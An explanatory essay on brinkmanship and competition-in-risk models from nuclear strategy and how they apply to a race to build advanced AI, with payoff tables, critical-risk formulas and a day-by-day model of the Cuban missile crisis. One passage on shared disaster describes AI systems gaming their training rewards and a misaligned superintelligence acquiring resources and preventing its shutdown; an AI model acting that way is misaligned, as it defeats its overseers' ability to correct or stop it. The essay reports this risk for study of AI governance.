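# Brinkmanship and competition in risk-taking as models of an AI race toward shared disaster

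## What brinkmanship is and why AI races are compared to it

Brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately creating a shared and growing chance of disaster so that the other side gives way. The word dates from 1956. That year John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, told *Life* magazine that getting to the verge of war without getting into it was "the necessary art", and his political opponent Adlai Stevenson, who probably coined the word, used it to attack him. Strategists and economists then developed a theory of brinkmanship, and later mathematical models of how much danger each side will accept and who backs down first. Researchers now apply similar models to the race to build advanced AI, in which a serious mistake by one competitor could ruin them all.

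### The threat that leaves something to chance

The theory of brinkmanship began with a puzzle about nuclear weapons. Suppose a government threatens to start a nuclear war unless its rival withdraws from some territory. Carrying out the threat would destroy the government too, so it would rather back down if the rival refused. The rival can foresee this and has no reason to withdraw. Yet nuclear powers tried to coerce each other during the Cold War, and sometimes succeeded.

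In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government that cannot credibly promise to start a war can still credibly do things that might start one. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", meaning a threat whose execution the threatener does not fully control. A government that says only that it may retaliate reveals that it will decide later, and its rival can guess what it will choose. That guess is much less useful when events could start a war regardless of what the government decides.

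Schelling traced the chance of an unintended war to false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misread intentions and officials acting on delegated authority. A decision made in a hurry may depend on who is in the room. He thought this was true even of orderly governments with cool-headed leaders, and he expected the odds of such a war to rise as forces went on alert. On this view, a small military force can be useful even where it would lose, because fighting it exposes the attacker to some chance of a much larger war. Schelling believed that the landing of US troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

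Schelling's most everyday example is a rowing boat. Nobody believes a passenger who says he will tip the boat over and drown everyone unless his companion rows. But if he starts rocking it, his companion has reason to worry, because the boat may tip over whether or not the passenger wants it to. Schelling also imagined a purer form of this threat, a box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and sets off total war if the wrong number comes up. The box's owner cannot stop it until the rival complies.

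Schelling compared a 1% chance of enormous disaster each week to steady weekly damage worth about 1% of that disaster. A side might bear this risk for a week or two, but over a year the cumulative chance of disaster is about 41%. Because the danger starts as soon as the threat does, a threat can be so large that the threatener would not dare to begin.

This idea led to the theory's best-known image. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, rather than a sharp cliff edge where a person can stand, look down and decide whether to jump. Nobody can tell exactly how slippery the slope is. Two rivals stand on it, roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can walk further down, where he might slip despite his best efforts and pull the other after him. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling returned to the roped climbers, added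 loose ground and gusty winds, and described nuclear crises as a competition in risk-taking. The outcome of such a contest depends on resolve, which is how much risk of disaster a side will accept before it gives way.

Schelling did not claim that walking down the slope always works. The rival may stand firm, hoping the initiator will lose his nerve first, and both then remain in danger until one of them backs down. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

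### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A number called a payoff represents how much a player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not lead to a good outcome for anyone.

The simplest model of a nuclear standoff is the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared Dulles's policy to this contest. Each player wants the other to yield, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

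| Chicken | Rival gives way | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Stand firm** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Three of these values matter in nearly every model of brinkmanship: the value of winning (W, here 1), the loss from yielding (L, here −1) and the loss from disaster (D, here −100). In two equilibria, one side stands firm and the other yields. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields.

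In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the rival stands firm with probability p, giving way earns −p on average and standing firm earns 1 − 101p. These are equal when p is 1/100, so each side stands firm one time in a hundred and they collide one time in ten thousand. If D is −1,000 instead, p drops to 1/1,000, so a worse disaster makes both sides more careful, at least in this equilibrium.

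The game of chicken, however, is an incomplete model of brinkmanship, because each driver makes a single all-or-nothing choice, whereas in Schelling's account a side repeatedly decides how much risk of disaster to accept.

The prisoner's dilemma is the other standard game, and the one people most often have in mind when they call an AI race inevitable. Each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition.

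| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, racing earns 3 instead of 2. If the rival races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. So in the only equilibrium, both race and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both held back.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken if the payoff for mutual racing drops from 1 to below 0. A large enough chance of disaster could lower it that far in an AI race. But this assumes that a side that holds back while its rival races still gets 0 because it is safe from any disaster the rival causes, which is doubtful with AI.

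### What an AI race is

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Artificial superintelligence would be far more capable. An AI race is a competition to build such systems before a rival does.

One of the two overlapping AI contests in late 2026 is between companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and firms such as Alibaba in China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

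The other contest is between the American and Chinese states. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear that both governments are racing. Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that the US could provoke a race by making policy as if one were already under way.

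In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). But industry insiders told Mills (2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*) that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

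A shared disaster is an outcome that ruins every contestant, whoever caused it. In AI, the most discussed example is loss of control. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would have reasons to acquire resources and to prevent its developers from switching it off, and it might be able to do both. People would be in danger whichever country built it. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat the harm as public, meaning that it falls on both the developer and the rival.

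Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is, and Rendall and colleagues accept that such a system's goals might not conflict with human ones at all. Still, Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe of this order. Haste plausibly raises the risk, because a developer in a hurry has less time to test a system and fix any problems the tests reveal.

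### Why people reach for the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The comparison is attractive because both technologies have peaceful and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and the rivalry between the United States and China resembles the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some proposals borrow directly from nuclear strategy. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz describes, each power would refrain from a bid for dominance because its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure.

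Critics answer that a nuclear weapon is a specific military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and that outsiders find hard to detect. People also don't agree about AI's dangers the way they do about a hydrogen bomb's. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they can make the comparison useful, because we also learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, provided someone checks which differences matter to the argument being made.

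Writers who use game theory model AI races with different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, associates brinkmanship with chicken, and races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also find the prisoner's dilemma in the case for racing, but they reject that case because they think racing raises several risks, brings less benefit than its advocates suppose, and makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too.

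### Risk as a signal and risk as a side effect

All these games model how bad the disaster is but not why anyone creates the danger, which is the biggest difference between a nuclear crisis and an AI race.

In brinkmanship, a side creates danger on purpose, as a signal meant to change what a rival does. The danger in an AI race is mostly a side effect of trying to win, and a contestant would remove it if it could do so without giving anything up. A company that skips a month of safety tests does so to save time. It gains nothing from the chance that its system will escape control, and would usually prefer that its rivals, customers and regulators not dwell on that chance.

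Schelling noted that the risk of accidental war might restrain an opponent even if it was a "by-product" of precautions that a government had strong reasons to take anyway. In his example, the Soviet Union could lower the danger by easing its pressure on other countries, so the danger worked as a threat even if nobody had designed it as one. An AI race could also produce brinkmanship in the full sense. If one nuclear power threatened another's data centres to stop it from reaching superintelligence, the resulting crisis would look much like those Schelling studied.

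For the ordinary danger of haste, though, three conclusions could change.

One difference between brinkmanship and an AI race is how the contestants view safety. A passenger who rocks a boat to get his way does not want a steadier boat, because the danger gives him leverage. An AI developer, however, would take a safety technique that was free and reliable. A model in which contestants value danger for its effect on a rival will therefore misjudge how AI developers respond to safety research.

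Brinkmanship and AI races also differ in whether rivals must know about the risk. A nuclear power that raises the risk of war to frighten an opponent has to let the opponent see it. The risk from haste in an AI race can build up in a laboratory whose own managers underestimate it, and it is just as dangerous if every competitor believes it is small.

Brinkmanship and an AI race may differ most in what happens when one side yields. In Schelling's crises, yielding ends the danger or at least reduces it, which is why fear of disaster pushes a side to yield. A developer that drops out of an AI race gives up the prize but still faces much of the risk, because its rival keeps racing.

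If that is so, making the disaster worse might not make anyone more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this claim to its extreme. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically, so it cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, and its size doesn't affect the result. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compare racing and restraint in a model of two firms, and find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, either can be one when the risk is intermediate, and only restraint is one when the risk is high.

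The results differ because the models make different assumptions. The cancellation works only if a developer faces the same danger whether it goes first or lets its rival go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses makes both itself and its rival safer. Whether fear of a shared disaster can slow an AI race therefore depends heavily on how much a contestant can reduce the danger by holding back.

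## How to calculate the risk a side will run before giving way

A side in a crisis can calculate how much risk of disaster it should accept by comparing what it expects from pressing on with what it expects from giving way. Its critical risk is the chance of disaster at which the two are equal. Robert Powell sets out a simple version of this calculation in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003).

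### The formula

In Powell's model, a crisis can end in three ways for a side. It gains W if its rival backs down, loses L if it backs down itself, and loses D, which is more than L, if events get out of control and lead to disaster.

Suppose a side knows that its rival will eventually yield unless disaster comes first, and that holding out until then carries a chance r of disaster. The side gains W with probability 1 − r and loses D with probability r. On average, pressing on pays

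(1 − r)W − rD

while giving way pays −L for certain. Pressing on is at least as good as giving way when

(1 − r)W − rD ≥ −L

The left side equals W − r(W + D), so this is the same as W + L ≥ r(W + D), or

r ≤ (W + L) / (W + D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, which Powell also uses to define a side's resolve. The top of the fraction is the gap between winning and giving way, and the bottom is the gap between winning and disaster. If giving way were as bad as disaster, the critical risk would be 100%.

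With W = 1, L = 1 and D = 10, the critical risk is 2/11, or about 18%. At a 10% risk, pressing on has an expected value of −0.1, which is better than the −1 from giving way. At a 30% risk, its expected value is −2.3, so the side should give way. The table changes one number at a time.

| | W | L | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18.2% |
| Winning is worth twice as much | 2 | 1 | 10 | 25.0% |
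| Giving way costs twice as much | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27.3% |
| Disaster is twice as bad | 1 | 1 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Disaster is ten times as bad | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2.0% |

Doubling the loss from giving way raises the risk a side will run slightly more than doubling the prize does, because a side that gives way suffers the extra loss for certain, while a side that presses on gets the extra prize only if it avoids disaster.

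A worse disaster makes any side more cautious, because D appears only in the denominator. When D is large, making it ten times larger cuts the critical risk to about a tenth. The expected loss a side will accept, which is the critical risk multiplied by D, therefore hardly changes. It is 1.8 when D is 10 and 2.0 when D is 100.

The formula assumes that giving way ends the danger, so it needs another term for cases such as an AI race, where it may not.

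A side with a critical risk of 18% would still rather run no risk at all. The political scientist Richard Betts described Schelling's strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach", and some critics have treated the caution of real leaders as evidence against the theory. Powell replies that leaders in a brinkmanship crisis face a series of terrible choices, and may be very reluctant to raise the risk but even more reluctant to back down.

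The numbers in the formula are also hard to measure. W, L and D are utilities, which represent a person's preferences among gambles, so the natural way to measure them is to find out which gambles the person would accept. A leader who is indifferent between backing down and an 18% chance of war has shown how bad backing down is to him, on a scale from war to victory. The formula is therefore nearly circular as a way of predicting how much risk a government will run. It is more useful for predicting whether a change in the stakes will make a government bolder or more cautious.

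### Where the idea came from

The critical-risk model goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he lectured in Boston on "The Art of Coercion", and RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, reprinted one of the lectures as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). In Ellsberg's game, the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the victim's choice or punish it. Punishment also hurts the threatener, so the victim has reason to think the threat is a bluff.

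With the starting case's payoffs, a victim who thinks there is an 80% chance that the threat is a bluff should still comply, because the remaining 20% chance of punishment is above its critical risk. The threatener has to make punishment plausible enough, and Ellsberg listed four ways to do it: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Ellsberg thought Hitler had actually been irrational. In another of the lectures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, he argued that the final decision to abandon Czechoslovakia to Hitler had depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats. He also described the Berlin crisis of the time as a contest in which each superpower tried to corner the other with threats without committing itself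 to war.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg applied the same arithmetic to a government's choice between launching a surprise nuclear attack and waiting. Waiting is a gamble because the other side might attack first. The government's critical risk is the chance of an enemy attack at which it would be indifferent between striking and waiting. If peace is worth 0, striking first is worth −50 and being struck first is worth −100, the critical risk is 50%. If being struck first is worth −200 instead, the critical risk falls to 25%, and an ambiguous radar warning is more likely to start a war.

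For this reason, Ellsberg wanted each superpower to have a high critical risk. He criticised a proposal to put vulnerable American missiles in Europe, because they would be useful mainly in a first strike and could make the Soviet Union more willing to strike first. In a brinkmanship crisis, however, a high critical risk increases the danger, because it makes a side willing to continue the confrontation.

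Robert Jervis and Glenn Snyder developed the idea further in 1972. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) trace one way of calculating critical risk to Jervis and another to Snyder, who also catalogued tactics for getting a rival to back down. Some tactics make giving way more attractive. If a face-saving concession cuts the rival's L from 1 to 0.5, its critical risk drops from 18% to about 14%. Others make standing firm less attractive, for example by raising D. A side can also try to convince the rival that it faces more danger than it thought, without changing its payoffs, which is the purpose of a public commitment to stand firm. Zagare and Kilgour are sceptical of the advice from this work, and quote Jervis's later judgement that there was "little evidence for the validity of the propositions".

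Zagare and Kilgour present Ellsberg's model as a version of chicken, which gives a somewhat different number from Powell's formula. In the earlier chicken table, each side was indifferent when the rival had a 1% chance of standing firm. With the same payoffs, Powell's formula gives about 2%. In chicken the two drivers choose at the same time, so a driver who swerves loses nothing if the other swerves too. In Powell's crisis, a side that gives way always loses L, which makes giving way less attractive, so the side will accept more risk to avoid it.

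### An auction in which the bids are risks

A side's critical risk is the highest risk of disaster it would accept if doing so were sure to make its rival yield. To find out who wins, one has to compare the two sides' critical risks.

Powell treats a crisis as an auction. The longer the crisis lasts, the greater the chance that events will have got out of control, so each side is in effect choosing how much risk to bid when it chooses how long to hold on. If one side is willing to let the risk reach 10% and the other 15%, the first quits at 10% and the second wins, unless disaster has already struck. Both have then run a 10% risk.

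Each side's bid is the most risk it will run before giving way. Unlike an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays, both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the less determined side drops out. Economists call this an all-pay, second-price auction. Entering without a chance of winning is a bad choice, since the loser still runs the risk it bid.

Suppose side A has the payoffs in the starting case and a critical risk of 18%. Side B values winning twice as much, so its critical risk is 25%. Each knows the other's critical risk, so A knows that B is willing to accept more risk than A is. If A holds on until the risk reaches 10% and then yields, it has a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average of −1.9. If A yields immediately, it loses only 1. So A yields immediately, and B wins without running any risk.

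Powell points out that the result is the same even if the two sides don't know the exact numbers, as long as both know which of them is more resolute.

This reasoning has a gap, because a side deciding whether to hold on a little longer should count only the danger still to come, not the danger it has already survived. If B became convinced that A would never quit, B would do best to yield at once, even though B's critical risk is higher. The argument is stronger when each new step in a crisis is more dangerous than the last and a side has to take the risk before its rival can respond. Eventually the next step alone carries, say, a 20% risk, which B would accept and A would not. Both can foresee that A will stop there, so A has no reason to start.

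### Why resolve matters more than military strength

The formula doesn't include the size of an army or the number of missiles. Once each side can devastate the other, a government has reason to run more risk because of what it stands to gain or lose, not simply because it has more weapons.

A small nuclear state can therefore prevail over a much stronger one. Suppose the United States is considering whether to overthrow the government of such a state. If W is 1, L is 0.5 and D is 10 for the United States, its critical risk is about 14%. The small state's leaders would lose power and perhaps their lives if they gave way, so their L might be 8. Even if disaster would be twice as bad for them, with a D of 20 and the same W of 1, their critical risk is 9/21, or about 43%, so the United States should back down. Powell reaches the same conclusion without these numbers. When the balance of resolve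 clearly favours a small nuclear state, it can deter the United States, and attempts to overthrow its regime are the main example.

Military technology can still change the outcome by changing the payoffs, as in Powell's example of missile defence. A defence that reduced the expected damage from a nuclear attack would lower D for the country that had it. If D fell from 10 to 5 in the starting case, the critical risk would rise from 18% to 33%. Powell expects a US missile defence to make a hostile small state somewhat more likely to back down, but also to increase the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. Unless the defence were extremely effective, it would also increase the risk of a weapon getting through. This would happen even if American leaders knew exactly how good their defences were, because they would be willing to push harder in a crisis.

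Strength could also matter in ways the model leaves out. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Powell acknowledged that standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role "largely by assumption". He built a model in which using more force can improve a side's position but also raises the risk.

The conclusion about resolve depends on both sides preferring giving way to suffering the disaster. Zagare and Kilgour object that theories modelled on chicken simply assume this. If a government would rather fight than submit, its L is larger than its D, the formula gives a number above 100%, and no amount of danger will make it yield. Powell thinks the assumption is reasonable for a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state. He cites McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, who argued that a decision that led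 to even one bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder.

### The crises that should never happen

If governments knew which of them was more resolute, the less resolute one would never start a crisis or resist a challenge. Yet the superpowers confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba, and for a time neither backed down. A model in which both sides know who is more resolute can explain why one gets its way without a fight, but not why two governments that both calculate correctly end up in a dangerous standoff.

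Powell answered in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) that governments often don't know who is more resolute. He noted that game theorists had generally left this uncertainty out of their models, though everyone recognised it as essential to crises. If each government thinks it is probably the more resolute, each may escalate in the hope that the other will back down. As the crisis continues, each learns that its rival is tougher than it had thought, until one decides that the danger is too great or disaster happens first.

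Powell found in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) that when neither side knows the other's resolve, the more resolute side may lose, and greater resolve can even make a side less likely to win. Governments that are unsure of each other's resolve also stop short of their critical risk. In one example in his 2003 article, a state with a critical risk of 10% runs only about a 1.5% risk of disaster, because holding on longer improves its chance of winning but does not guarantee that the rival will yield.

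## How to solve a crisis when neither side knows the other's resolve

When neither government knows how much danger the other will accept, each has to guess when the other will quit, knowing that the other is guessing too. Ellsberg's critical-risk calculations did not address this problem. O'Neill (1990) points out in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that Ellsberg assumed a probability that the rival would stand firm and worked out the best response to it. A game theorist has to derive that probability from the rival's own incentives.

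One way to solve such a crisis is to treat it as a war of attrition, a contest in which losses or risk grow until one side quits. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a day-by-day version and used it to estimate how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war.

### A crisis that moves one day at a time

Each day, the two sides choose at the same time whether to give way or hold on. If only one gives way, it loses L and the other gains W. If both give way, each gets 0. If both hold on, disaster strikes with probability r, and otherwise the crisis continues the next day. The risk r rises every day and reaches 100% on the last day, so the crisis has to end.

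Both sides know W, L and the risk on each day, but each knows only its own D, which measures how bad disaster would be for it. Each side's D is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A side with a low D is more resolute, because its critical risk is higher. If its D is below L, it never quits, because it prefers disaster to giving way.

The sides that dread disaster most drop out first. Each day therefore has a threshold, and a side gives way that day if its D is above the threshold. If the crisis continues into Wednesday, each side can infer that the other's D is below Tuesday's threshold.

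To find the threshold on the last day, call it T, and call the previous day's threshold S. The rival's D lies somewhere between 0 and S, and the rival stands firm if its D is below T, so the chance that it stands firm is T/S. A side that gives way loses L if the rival stands firm and nothing if the rival gives way too. A side that holds on gains W if the rival gives way and suffers disaster if it doesn't. A side whose D is exactly T must find the two choices equally good:

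−L(T/S) = W(S − T)/S − T(T/S)

which simplifies to

W(S − T) = T(T − L)

On earlier days a side also has to think about tomorrow. A side exactly at today's threshold would certainly quit tomorrow, so it is really choosing between quitting today and quitting a day later. If tomorrow's threshold is U, a rival that holds on today will hold on tomorrow with probability U/T. Waiting a day wins W if the rival quits today. If the rival holds on, waiting brings a chance r of disaster and a chance 1 − r of reaching tomorrow, when the side expects to lose L(U/T). Setting this equal to the value of quitting today gives

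W(S − T) = rT² + (1 − r)LU − LT

When r is 100%, this becomes the last-day equation. If the right-hand side is negative, nobody gives way that day and the threshold doesn't change.

These equations have to be solved backward. Dixit and colleagues guess a last-day threshold slightly above L and calculate the threshold for the day before, then the day before that, until they reach the start of the crisis. The number they get there should equal the maximum possible D. If it doesn't, they adjust the guess and try again.

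### Two small examples

The logic is easier to see in crises that last only a day or two. The examples that follow are simplified illustrations and do not come from Dixit and colleagues. In all of them W and L are 1 and the maximum D is 10, which reduces the equation to

S = rT² + (1 − r)U

Suppose the crisis lasts a single day, and disaster is certain if neither side gives way. Then 10 = T², so the threshold T is about 3.16. Each side stands firm with a probability of about 32%. The chance that both stand firm and disaster follows is 10%.

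Both governments would rather fight than yield in only a tenth of these disasters. That requires both to have a D below 1, which happens in 1% of crises. In the other nine-tenths of disasters, at least one side would rather have yielded than suffered disaster, but gambled that its rival would yield.

If the crisis has an earlier day on which holding on carries only a 20% risk, the thresholds become about 6.3 on the first day and 2.5 on the second. A side with a D of 5, which would have yielded at once in the one-day crisis, now holds on for the first day in case its rival quits, then gives up. So a government can rationally enter a crisis without intending to hold on to the end.

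The chance of disaster is about 8% on the first day and 5% on the second, for a total of 13%. Adding a milder step has made the crisis more dangerous overall because it leads more governments to stay in. Those that remain on the second day are more cautious than governments in the one-day crisis because they know they face a tougher rival, but their caution offsets only part of the extra risk.

The total also depends on how dangerous the first day is.

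| Risk on the first day if both hold on | First-day threshold | Last-day threshold | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first day | – | 3.2 | 10% |
| 10% | 8.6 | 2.9 | 15% |
| 20% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 11% |

A first day with a 10% risk of disaster adds more to the total risk than one with a 50% risk, because few governments back down at 10% and most do at 50%.

### The Cuban missile crisis

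In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington and most major American cities. A U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites in mid-October. President Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October and called together a group of advisers, later known as ExComm. At first they seriously discussed only air strikes and an invasion, but they gradually came to favor a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles.

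The blockade took effect on 24 October. Some Soviet ships stopped or turned around, and others kept sailing. On Friday 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. He then publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. On Saturday a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba. The Americans were planning an air strike for early the next week, and Douglas Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, said, "We haven't got but one more day."

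That Saturday, Kennedy's brother Robert privately made the Soviet ambassador an offer. The United States would promise not to invade Cuba, and would remove its missiles from Turkey within months as long as Moscow kept that part secret. Khrushchev announced on Sunday morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles, though he had apparently decided to do so before the offer reached him.

Dixit and colleagues argue that Khrushchev sent the missiles because he misjudged Kennedy. He thought Kennedy was weak and would accept them, much as the Soviets had accepted the American missiles in Turkey. The simplest account of these events is that Kennedy threatened nuclear war and Khrushchev gave in, but Dixit and colleagues object that this can't explain why the Soviets sent the missiles if they could foresee having to remove them.

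The Soviets also behaved like the side with a D of 5 during the crisis. Their leadership secretly decided on 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw in return for a promise not to invade, but it kept looking for a better deal, and the Americans knew none of this.

In their model of the crisis, Dixit and colleagues set W and L at 1 and the maximum D at 10, so that one government in ten would never give way. They set the daily risk at 1% on 16 October and raised it to 100% on 28 October, because American invasion plans would have gone ahead if Khrushchev had not yielded that day. These inputs are guesses informed by the history. They report that their results did not change substantially when they tried maximum values of D between 5 and 20.

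The table shows six of the thirteen days, with figures from an earlier version of the paper, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019). The last column is lower than the assumed risk because one side may give way that day.

| October 1962 | Event | Assumed risk if both hold on | Threshold for D | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Kennedy sees the photographs | 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
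| 22 | Kennedy announces the blockade | 10% | 4.3 | 7% |
| 24 | The blockade takes effect | 20% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 26 | Khrushchev makes his private offer | 50% | 1.8 | 30% |
| 27 | A Soviet missile shoots down a U-2 | 75% | 1.4 | 46% |
| 28 | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal | 100% | 1.2 | 71% |

So the chance of disaster on the last Saturday of the crisis was close to 50%, given that the crisis had lasted until then. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara feared he might be watching his last sunset that evening, which Dixit and colleagues find understandable.

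They also report that the chance of disaster over all thirteen days was near 60%, but this figure does not follow from their other numbers. Multiplying each day's assumed risk by the chance that disaster has not already struck and the chance that both sides are still holding on, then adding the thirteen results, gives about 16%, much closer to the 13% in the two-day example. The total is this low because most crises in the model end early, when one side gives way. Only about one in 200 reaches the last Saturday. From that morning on, the chance of disaster is about 57%, so a figure near 60% describes the danger at that point better than at the outset.

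Dixit and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for why the real crisis lasted so long when such long crises are rare in the model. The first is that both sides were unusually hard-line. Even if the Soviet side really conceded on 22 October, its D was only about 4.3. The second is that both sides underestimated the risk until the near-collisions of the final two days. The leaders knowingly accept great danger in the first explanation but don't notice it in the second, and we can't tell which is right from the length of the crisis alone.

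The model also leaves no room for compromise, although the actual crisis ended in one. Neither side can adjust the risk except by giving way, which ends the danger at once. Schelling's climbers, by contrast, choose how far down the slope to go. Dixit and colleagues defend this departure from Schelling by arguing that the leaders in 1962 had very poor control over the danger.

### Why estimates of the danger differed so much

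On the day the blockade took effect, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20%. Others report that he later put it at between one in three and even. Ellsberg served in one of the working groups during the crisis, and he and his immediate superiors put the chance at between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

Ellsberg reasoned that the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, so a minimally rational Khrushchev would have to back down. Senior officials' higher estimates of the risk of war astounded him. He later decided that they had been right, because he and other junior participants had not known how far the leaders were losing control of events, which the leaders themselves realised very late.

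Many of the dangers came from people who were following their own orders, habits or fears:

- General Curtis LeMay, the chief of the US Air Force, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points and toward Soviet airspace without Kennedy's knowledge.
- The US Navy mostly kept to its standard blockade procedures, although McNamara had explicitly told it to be gentler.
- A local Soviet commander had the U-2 shot down over Cuba because he read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.
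- Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, ordered his forces to fire on American planes, and refused when the Soviet ambassador asked him to rescind the order.

The most alarming incident involved a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. In the usual account, three officers had to agree before firing it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dixit and colleagues also describe a more recent version by the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the submarine had surfaced at night when American planes dropped flares to light their photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to dive and ready the torpedo. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, so he saw an American destroyer signal an apology. He went below and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

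Stories like these make Ellsberg's original estimate hard to defend, but they don't show whether the true figure was 10% or 50%. The model can't be used to determine the figure either, because Dixit and colleagues chose its daily risks partly to match Kennedy's estimates.

### How the more resolute side can lose

In the equilibrium that Dixit and colleagues calculate, both sides use the same thresholds, so the side with the lower D always holds on at least as long as its rival. This need not be true of brinkmanship in general. Powell found in 1988 that the more resolute side may lose, and he therefore called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

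Powell's model is different, but the one-day example shows how this is possible. Besides the equilibrium in which both sides have a threshold of 3.16, the example has others in which one side is more stubborn than the other. Suppose both governments expect side A to stand firm unless its D is above 8. Side B then faces an 80% chance that A will stand firm, so B gives way unless its own D is below 1.25. Because B will probably give way, A is right to be stubborn.

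Now suppose that A's D is 7 and B's is 2. By Powell's formula, A's critical risk is 25% and B's is 67%, so B is much more resolute. B still gives way, because it expects A to hold on and would rather lose 1 than 2. The overall chance of disaster is still 10%, as in the original equilibrium. Only each side's expectation of what the other will do has changed, and this is enough to make the more resolute side lose.

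Powell also found that a state with more resolve can expect a worse result. One reason may be that a higher L increases a state's resolve but also makes it suffer more whenever it backs down.

In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) study what they call contests of nerves, in which no government can create danger more easily than another. In every equilibrium of every such contest, a more resolved government runs at least as great a risk of war as a less resolved one would in its place, and does at least as well. This conclusion seems at first to contradict Powell's.

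In one example, a government can choose a safe policy, with a 5% risk of war and otherwise a settlement worth 0.4, or a dangerous one, with a 20% risk and a settlement worth 0.75. If war is worth −1 to the government, the dangerous policy has an expected value of 0.40 and the safe one 0.33. If war is worth −2, the dangerous policy's expected value falls to 0.20 and the safe one's to 0.28, so a government that minds war less takes the greater risk.

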